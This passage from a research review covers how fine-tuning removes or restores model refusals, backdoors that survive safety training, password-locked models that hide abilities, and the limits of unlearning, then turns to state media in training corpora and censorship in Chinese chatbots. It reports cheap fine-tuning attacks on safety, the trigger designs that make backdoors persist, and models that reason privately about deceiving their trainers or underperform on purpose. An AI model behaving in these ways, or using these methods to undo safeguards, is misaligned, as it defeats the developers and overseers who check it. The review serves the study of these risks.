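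RL can also remove answers a model could previously give, which is more useful to a censor than adding capabilities. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, models stopped producing some correct solutions that nobody had tried to suppress, because training favoured other answers. A developer who rewarded only the official account of an event could expect competing accounts to become rarer in the same way, even if the training data contained no refusals. Users who asked once would probably not see those accounts, although the base model might still produce them in a few samples out of a hundred.

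## Tests that fine-tune a model to remove or restore behaviour

Training can stop a model from showing a behaviour while leaving most of what produced it in the weights. A base model may sometimes give answers that its post-trained version never gives, and a poisoned model may behave well until its input contains the trigger. To find out what remains, researchers fine-tune a finished model a little and measure which behaviours disappear or return.

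### Safety training lost and regained

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Ten other examples with no explicitly harmful content had much the same effect. They tested this with 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The attacks used far fewer examples than the thousands or millions that developers had used to make such models safe.

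Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less harmless.

These models are now old, but more recent experiments have had similar results. In 2025, Tan, Huang and Li fine-tuned Llama models on about 50 harmless-looking examples to make them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. That year, O'Brien and colleagues also found that training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a newer safeguard.

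Refusals are also easy to restore. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, fine-tuned three chat models on 87 harmful questions with answers, then "re-aligned" them by training on 20 refusals. The two Llama models also received 400 ordinary conversations in the second round. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered in two tests, one with 300 requests and one with 50.

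| Model and test | Original model | After harmful examples | After re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, 300 requests | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, 300 requests | 0.3% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 300 requests | 4.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, 50 requests | 2% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, 50 requests | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 requests | 16% | 94% | 0% |

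Twenty refusals are too few to teach a model which of 300 new requests are harmful. The models must have kept the ability to make that distinction throughout, and the two rounds of training changed how they acted on it. Re-alignment left GPT-3.5 Turbo more cautious than it had been originally. It answered 16% of the requests in the smaller test before the attack and none after re-alignment. Both tests contain only harmful requests, so they would not show whether it had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

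### Backdoors that survive safety training

Re-alignment is harder when the harmful behaviour depends on a trigger, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot put it in the training examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and to insert flaws when it gave the next. SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. This training could teach the models to recognize the trigger more exactly, making the backdoor harder to find.

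By contrast, Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger for harmful requests during pretraining, and it no longer produced unsafe answers after ordinary post-training. The two experiments differ in many ways, so their results could differ for several reasons.

One possible explanation for the difference is the amount of poison. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. But Zhang's team used 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than other backdoors have needed, so quantity alone is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, Zhang's models never learned the behaviour properly. The team could not easily score this attack on the base models, which do not yet hold conversations, so nobody knows how strong the backdoor was before post-training.

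Model size may also matter. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in their largest models, while the models of Zhang and colleagues had at most 7 billion parameters and little training for their size. The studies also differ in that some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to write private reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. These models' backdoors were especially persistent, even after the team trained the models to give the same answers without the reasoning.

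Cao and colleagues' backdoors show that hidden reasoning is not necessary. They fine-tuned the same three chat models on several hundred ordinary conversations and 20 harmful questions, which the models were trained to answer when a trigger was present and refuse otherwise. They then re-aligned the models at three strengths, where a higher strength meant more passes through the clean data. The table gives the attack success rate on the larger test for two triggers, a short phrase and a passage longer than the question itself.

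| Model and trigger | Before re-alignment | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, short phrase | 72.3% | 3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, long passage | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, short phrase | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, long passage | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, short phrase | 83.3% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, long passage | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |

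The choice of trigger made much more difference than the choice of model. The larger Llama model kept more of the backdoor when the trigger was the long passage, but the smaller one kept more when the trigger was a long string of random words (51% against 25% after heavy re-alignment). These results therefore give little support to model size as an explanation.

Cao and colleagues explain the trigger's effect from the smaller Llama model's activations, which they compared using cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Adding the short phrase to a harmful question hardly changed the activations, which had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.95 to those for the question alone. With the long passage, the similarity fell to between 0.43 and 0.72, and the activations were closer to those for the passage alone. If a model processes a question in nearly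 the same way with and without the trigger, training it to refuse the question without the trigger should also affect its response when the trigger is present, but if the trigger dominates, this training may not change the planted response. This is only a correlation, but a wider comparison of five styles of text also found that longer triggers generally lasted better.

Heavier re-alignment removes more of the backdoor but can damage the model. Cao and colleagues report that the three re-aligned models scored 15%, 25% and 9% lower than the originals on a benchmark of general conversation. The attack itself caused part of that decline, and re-alignment alone lowered the scores by about 6%, 18% and 4%. A developer would also have little reason to try heavy re-alignment, because the backdoored models already refused almost all harmful requests in the larger test when the trigger was absent.

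Latent adversarial training, a later method, tries to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. It searches for changes to a model's activations that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that it removes backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training. If the explanation based on activations is right, the approach makes sense because it can cover some of the internal states that an unknown trigger would produce.

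The phase in which the attacker acts does not explain the results either, because some backdoors from each phase survived and others did not.

| Planted behaviour | Planted in | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Survived |
| Harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Survived in larger models |
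| Harmful compliance (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | No measurable effect left |
| Flawed code (Hubinger and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Survived |
| Harmful compliance (Sanderson and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO | Near zero |
| Harmful compliance, long trigger (Cao and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT on refusals | Mostly survived light re-alignment |

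Safety data directly trains a model against harmful compliance, and clean training removed this behaviour in two of the three cases. The exception had an unusually long trigger. The best predictor of whether a backdoor survives clean training therefore seems to be how closely the clean examples resemble the situation in which the backdoor acts.

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid an ability and tried to bring it back, whereas backdoor experiments plant a bad behaviour and try to remove it. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a 7-billion-parameter programming model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned each locked model without using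 the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less information than a whole program.

The model also recovered abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Training on one group of mathematics problems unlocked the others, and training on one subject often helped with other subjects, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations on a subject that the team had never locked did not help much. To undo an induced refusal about one event, training the model on answers to other questions it refuses would therefore probably work better than training it on general conversation.

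The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked models outperformed it but often remained well below their hidden ability, however many examples they were trained on. A safety tester with mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the imitated model sometimes succeeded, but did worse in mathematics, where that model rarely succeeded. It failed when the locked model produced only random tokens. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning cannot learn from successes that never appear in its samples.

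Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden these abilities by fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than other kinds of training. To check, they trained tiny models with 18 million parameters from scratch, so that some learned the password from the beginning. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, but still only a small number. Censoring a model from the start of pretraining might therefore make the censorship somewhat harder to remove, but not permanent, as long as the training data still contained the forbidden knowledge. The team did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, which a determined censor might do.

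### Facts after unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. It is hard to test by fine-tuning, because examples that contain the missing facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by dividing unrelated facts into two groups. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. If the model could answer the test questions, the facts must have remained in its weights, because the retraining data did not contain them.

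Most tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were the years of historical events, exam questions from different fields, and questions related to dangerous knowledge. One unlearning method was RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted subject. Another trained the model to make the forbidden text less probable, and a third trained it on wrong answers. The researchers measured

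recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

after giving both models the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's margin over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

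Stronger unlearning still did not erase the facts. With one RMU setting, the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining recovered most of the answers about historical dates.

The results differed for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years, then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the information in place, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. That is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen these birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining.

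This result comes from only one dataset. But if facts added by fine-tuning are easier to erase than what a model learns in pretraining, the many experiments that plant poison by fine-tuning may underestimate how durable it would be in a real corpus.

The test can show that a model retains knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model might suppress each fact in a different way, so that recovering some would not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training a model to suppress some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining quickly raised it to 83%, though suppression that arises naturally might be harder to reverse.

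The results give a censor another reason to leave knowledge out of the training data rather than unlearn it later, since knowledge that a model never learned cannot come back in this way.

### A thin layer over an intact ability

These recoveries would make sense if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such a change inside small models whose training they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could solve the new task by counting *a* as before and adding one.

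The evidence suggests that the model kept its ability to count a's after fine-tuning. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of its performance on this original task and damaged its performance on the new one. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". When they trained the model to count a's again, it needed between 100 and 1,000 steps in more favourable cases and at most about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had not learned to count a's in pretraining.

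The team then tested models that write children's stories. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they trained a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After the first fine-tuning, some models still wrote twists in up to 69% of stories, so their recovery is not very informative. The two models that had dropped to 12%, the same rate as the control, give the fairest comparison.

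| Steps of renewed training | Two models that had learned twists | Model that had not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% and 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% and 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% and 75% | 81% |

The models that had once learned twists recovered faster, but these percentages are uncertain. Nearly all correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 16, so each probably comes from a very small sample. The prediction error, which is better evidence, fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models but never reached the same level in the controls.

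Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper around a model's existing computation. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and the higher rate sometimes changed the underlying computation. The long post-training of a current model may therefore change it too.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by another team led by Qi, describes a different kind of shallowness, in which safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins with an apology will usually continue as a refusal, so training can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. If later training changed the opening, the rest of the answer would have little protection.

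A result from Cao and colleagues supports this. They planted a backdoor in Llama models using examples that did not contain full harmful answers, but the models still wrote full harmful answers when the trigger appeared. Leaving out the full answers did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which learned to give only what the examples contained. The paper on token depth also reports that safety training lasts better when it extends further into the answer, or when fine-tuning limits changes to the opening tokens. A censor could use either approach to protect induced refusals, just as a developer could use it to protect legitimate ones.

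### The compression argument

These accounts describe where fine-tuning acts but do not say why its effects should be weaker than those of pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason based on data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because it can give short codes to likely tokens. A token with probability p takes about

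−log₂ p

bits. A token with a probability of one half therefore takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Adding these lengths over a dataset gives the quantity that pretraining and SFT minimize, apart from a constant factor.

Ji and colleagues then treat a model as if it had to compress its pretraining data and its alignment data together. The model has limited capacity, and a small saving on a huge dataset is worth more than a large saving on a small one. When fine-tuning disturbs the model, its performance should therefore suffer much more on the smaller dataset. Their theorem says that the change on the alignment data is larger by a factor proportional to

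k = n₁ / n₂

where n₁ is the size of the pretraining dataset and n₂ is the size of the alignment dataset.

A simpler calculation shows where such a ratio can come from. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average code lengths per token on the two datasets. Joint training minimizes

n₁L₁ + n₂L₂

At the minimum, a small change to the weights leaves this total almost unchanged, so

n₁ΔL₁ + n₂ΔL₂ ≈ 0

and ΔL₂ must be k times as large as ΔL₁, with the opposite sign. For Olmo 3, k is about 130. A disturbance that shortened the code for pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token would lengthen the code for post-training data by about 0.13 bits. (In the theorem, both datasets suffer, but the smaller one still suffers far more.)

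Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker one stretches more. They call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution "elasticity", and divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound, which makes an aligned model return quickly.

The test of resistance used three versions of a model saved during SFT. Training later versions on the responses of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is consistent with resistance, but there are other possible explanations. The later version had already passed through the earlier state, and an earlier version's responses may be easier to predict.

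To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was faster in larger models, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

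The results on pretraining data match the theorem's prediction, because more pretraining makes k larger. More positive examples make k smaller and, in the comparison with springs, should stiffen the weaker spring and reduce the damage. But the models with the most positive training lost the most. The rebound may be real, but the theorem does not seem to explain it.

### Surviving backdoors as a test

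The compression argument is consistent with some evidence from other experiments. It predicts that even harmless fine-tuning will weaken safety training, as Qi and colleagues observed. It also fits Al Mamun and colleagues' finding that the refusals they planted became much rarer after they trained the model on examples about cricket.

The surviving backdoors are harder to explain. Cao and colleagues planted theirs with only 20 triggered examples, so by size alone it should have been the easiest to remove, but with the long passage as the trigger it still worked on at least 91% of test questions after light re-alignment. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also came from fine-tuning and should have faded as later training changed the model, but it survived.

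Re-alignment without a trigger took only 20 refusals in the first experiment by Cao and colleagues. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse as an assistant does, so harmful examples should move a chat model back towards its pretrained state, and refusals should move it away again. If there is a pull towards that state, it was too weak to make re-alignment difficult in this experiment.

The theorem leaves out two things that could explain these failures. It treats the data as if the model trained on it all at once, but the order matters. Souly and colleagues found that clean examples weakened a backdoor when the model trained on them after the poison, but the same number made little difference when mixed in with the poison. The theorem also concerns averages over whole datasets. A backdoor affects only prompts with the trigger, and clean data contains no such prompts. Clean training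 can therefore change the average a lot without affecting the planted response, unless the model processes both kinds of prompt in a similar way.

The same reasoning applies to poison from pretraining. Harmful compliance disappeared in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the safety examples covered similar requests, even though elasticity might seem to protect poison that belongs to the larger dataset. The demonstrations that Hu and colleagues planted faded while the declarations survived, perhaps also because the demonstrations were more similar to the clean data.

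The size of a dataset may still affect how quickly a behaviour fades once later training begins to affect it. To separate the effect of size from that of similarity, researchers could plant the same backdoor at equal strength in several copies of a model. They could then fine-tune each copy on clean data, varying the amount of data and how closely its prompts resemble the triggered ones. If similarity matters more than size, a few hundred examples with closely matching prompts should weaken the backdoor more than a large general dataset does.

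## Observations of government influence on real corpora and chat models

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to plant or remove and could compare the result with an untouched model. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a commercial chatbot. If they find a government's wording in a corpus, or a refusal in a chatbot's answer, they have to work out where it came from and whether anyone meant to influence a model. States wrote propaganda and blocked websites long before language models existed, so both can affect what a model learns without anyone having planned it.

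### A censored encyclopedia

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and accepts only government media as sources on subjects such as national leaders. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement of 1989, the site automatically returned an error.

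The Chinese government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Research on an earlier block found that even people who were not blocked contributed less afterwards, probably because they had fewer readers. Baidu Baike had grown to 16 times the size of Chinese Wikipedia by 2019, which made it attractive as training data. A state can therefore shrink an independent source by blocking it, and push developers towards a source that the state controls.

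To measure the political associations of a word t, Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average of cos(t, a) − average of cos(t, b)

where a runs over a set of positive words, b runs over a set of negative words, and cos is the cosine similarity. They then divided the average difference between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a result of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

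When the positive words were about stability and prosperity and the negative words were about chaos and decline, the effect was −0.62 for freedom, −0.50 for democracy and +1.05 for the Chinese Communist Party. Baidu Baike was thus less favourable to freedom and democracy and more favourable to the party. With a general list of positive and negative words, the effect for democracy was similar, but the effect for freedom disappeared.

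The results for dissidents were inconsistent, at −0.91 with the first set of words and +0.50 with the second. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people to give their names strong associations. Of 18 figures whom the party denounces, two thirds had more links on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Wikipedia is much smaller. Omission seems to have left the names with weak associations rather than hostile ones.

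The team also used the embeddings in programs that classify news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was about 83% accurate with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 82% with Wikipedia's, so a developer comparing overall scores would have seen little difference. But the programs that used Baidu Baike's embeddings consistently rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those that used Wikipedia's.

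Yang and Roberts say they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias, such as who chooses to edit them. The censorship was deliberate but aimed at readers, and nothing in the study suggests that officials were thinking about training data.

### State-scripted news in training corpora

Both researchers later joined a larger project on language models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that trace Chinese state media from open corpora to the answers of commercial chatbots.

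One study started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%). Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

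The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this ratio compares copies found on any site with pages from one site. When the team used a similar method to search for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the state's wording, which other sites had repeated.

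Companies do not publish the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases that are typical of state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably trained on state media, but the test does not show how much, because the team chose the most distinctive phrases.

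To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. Each copy received up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web text. The team then gave every copy the same instruction training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model that had received only the instruction training.

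After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so, which means the scripts had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese or more news about the same events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

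This is the only one of the six studies that changes a model's training data, so it is the only direct evidence that state media causes more favourable answers. The effect in commercial training is probably smaller, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance the articles and was trained on them at the end of pretraining, when new text has the most influence. The 80% figure also measures how often answers were more favourable, not by how much. Still, the slant persisted after instruction training, perhaps because English examples on general subjects do not counter a slant on Chinese politics.

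### Audits of commercial models

The retrained Llama's slant was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

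With language models as judges, the share was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The team found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Even without state pressure, people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues treat English as a reasonable baseline, but English text also has political leanings.

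The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so these languages do not produce more favourable answers about every government. The finding is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

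All the models in the published audits are now old. Waight and colleagues replicate the memorization test and the two language comparisons on the project's website, using models that were current when the paper came out.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for each result, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. If so, it works much like poisoning but is not an attack, because the governments were addressing their own citizens. The team found signs of a similar effect with vaccination schedules, which health agencies publish without intending to deceive. A government that learned of these results could start publishing material to influence models.

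### Languages with little text online

State media makes up a small part of the web in major languages but a much larger part in some minor ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) collects 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of web corpora prepared for training language models. About half of the articles are repeats from different crawls. The paper's definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so it also records whether a government controls each outlet's editorial decisions.

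The highest share was in Uyghur, where state media supplied 17.8% of all pages. Controlled outlets published 58.5% of these:

0.178 × 0.585 ≈ 0.104

About 10% of the Uyghur pages therefore came from controlled outlets. The controlled category includes both Chinese outlets and broadcasters funded by the United States government, such as Radio Free Asia, which was reclassified as controlled in 2025. In Norwegian Nynorsk, 7.7% of pages came from state media but none came from controlled outlets, so a large share of state media does not always mean propaganda.

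Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages, counting pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues found a higher share, 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, because they counted copied wording wherever it appeared. Since 12% of these copies were on known government or news sites, copies on those sites make up about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The close match between the two results is partly luck, because the corpora and lists of outlets differ.

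In English, state media of all kinds made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in each crawl, but the portion of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets began to block crawlers, so their page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed much less. Publishers who protect their work can therefore leave a corpus more dependent on governments that make theirs freely available, which resembles omission even though nobody intended to censor anything.

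Li and colleagues let four models search these articles before answering questions about disputed territories, but did not train models on them. When a question was in a country's language and the model could search only that country's state media, the model's answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners. A government can thus influence a chatbot that searches the web even if its articles never enter a training corpus. Governments publish such articles to persuade people abroad, but the study gives no evidence that they also aim to persuade models.

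### A developer that removed propaganda

Some developers filter out state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from Tilde, a Latvian company. To keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data, the developers first removed websites on blacklists of such sources. Many of these sites are banned in the EU, partly because of Latvia's media regulator.

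The team still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They automatically sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The filter was meant to remove a point of view, but it removed texts by subject. A Russian historian's careful account of a war, or an article by an exiled journalist who opposes the invasion of Ukraine, could easily be grouped with propaganda. The model may therefore give less informed answers about these subjects in Russian, although it can still learn about them from text in its other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so their benchmarks would not show whether the filter changed the model's political answers.

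The developer explicitly chose to change what its model would learn. This counts as omission if classified only by the change to the data. One government also affected the corpus indirectly, because a regulator's decisions about which sites its citizens may visit helped determine which text the model could be trained on.

### Political content without a government behind it

Training data can have a political slant even when no state has shaped it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of English documents from six datasets. Some documents in each sample had a political slant, and the rest were neutral or not about politics.

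| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political material than the pretraining data, but that material is more one-sided. The true imbalance may be somewhat larger than measured, because the classifier recognized 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

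Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions that documents took on eight policy issues with the positions of models trained on those documents, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, which suggests that pretraining set the direction and post-training mainly strengthened it. But the base model was trained on instruction data during midtraining, so its leanings may not come from web text alone.

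The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining datasets correlate even more closely with one another (0.96 on average). Each model would therefore probably match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the models by a similar amount.

Nobody suspects a government of arranging this slant, but it complicates the audits of commercial models because an answer in English is not a neutral standard for judging an answer in Chinese.

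### China's rules for developers

China's government has stated openly that it wants to control what models produce. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that would incite subversion or harm the nation's image.

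China's rules require developers to ensure that their training data is lawful and to prevent illegal content by screening output and retraining models. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release. The CAC reported that 238 services had completed this process in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by the European think tank CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

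The CAC also tests how models respond to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. It also said other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report on BaiChuan is direct evidence that a government has pressed a developer to change its training data, although "questionable" sources could include spam or stolen text as well as political material.

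The rules let developers decide how to comply. A developer could filter the corpus, train the model to refuse, or put a separate filter around the finished model. Only the first two change the model itself, and readers can't tell from the law which method a developer chose.

### Refusals and slanted answers in Chinese models

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones, released between 2023 and 2025, with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked every question 100 times in separate conversations.

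When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question or left out its main point, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

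The gap could have causes other than the law, and Pan and Xu checked several. On 30 less sensitive topics, the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if censorship of the Chinese web had affected their training data. But the language of the question made less difference than the model's country of origin, and Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot account for the whole gap.

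This last argument is weaker than the others. It assumes that the effects of Chinese training text appear mainly in answers to questions in Chinese, but in the Llama experiment the Chinese articles affected answers in English too. A model trained on a lot of censored Chinese text could therefore differ from an American one in both languages.

ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that was released before the rules took effect, also refused least often. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

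*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a design that separates political censorship from general caution more clearly. It gives four Chinese and four American models 58 political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the Chinese models refused 50% of the political requests and 30% of the others, while the American models refused 25% and 20%. The effect specific to politics would be

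(50 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 15 percentage points

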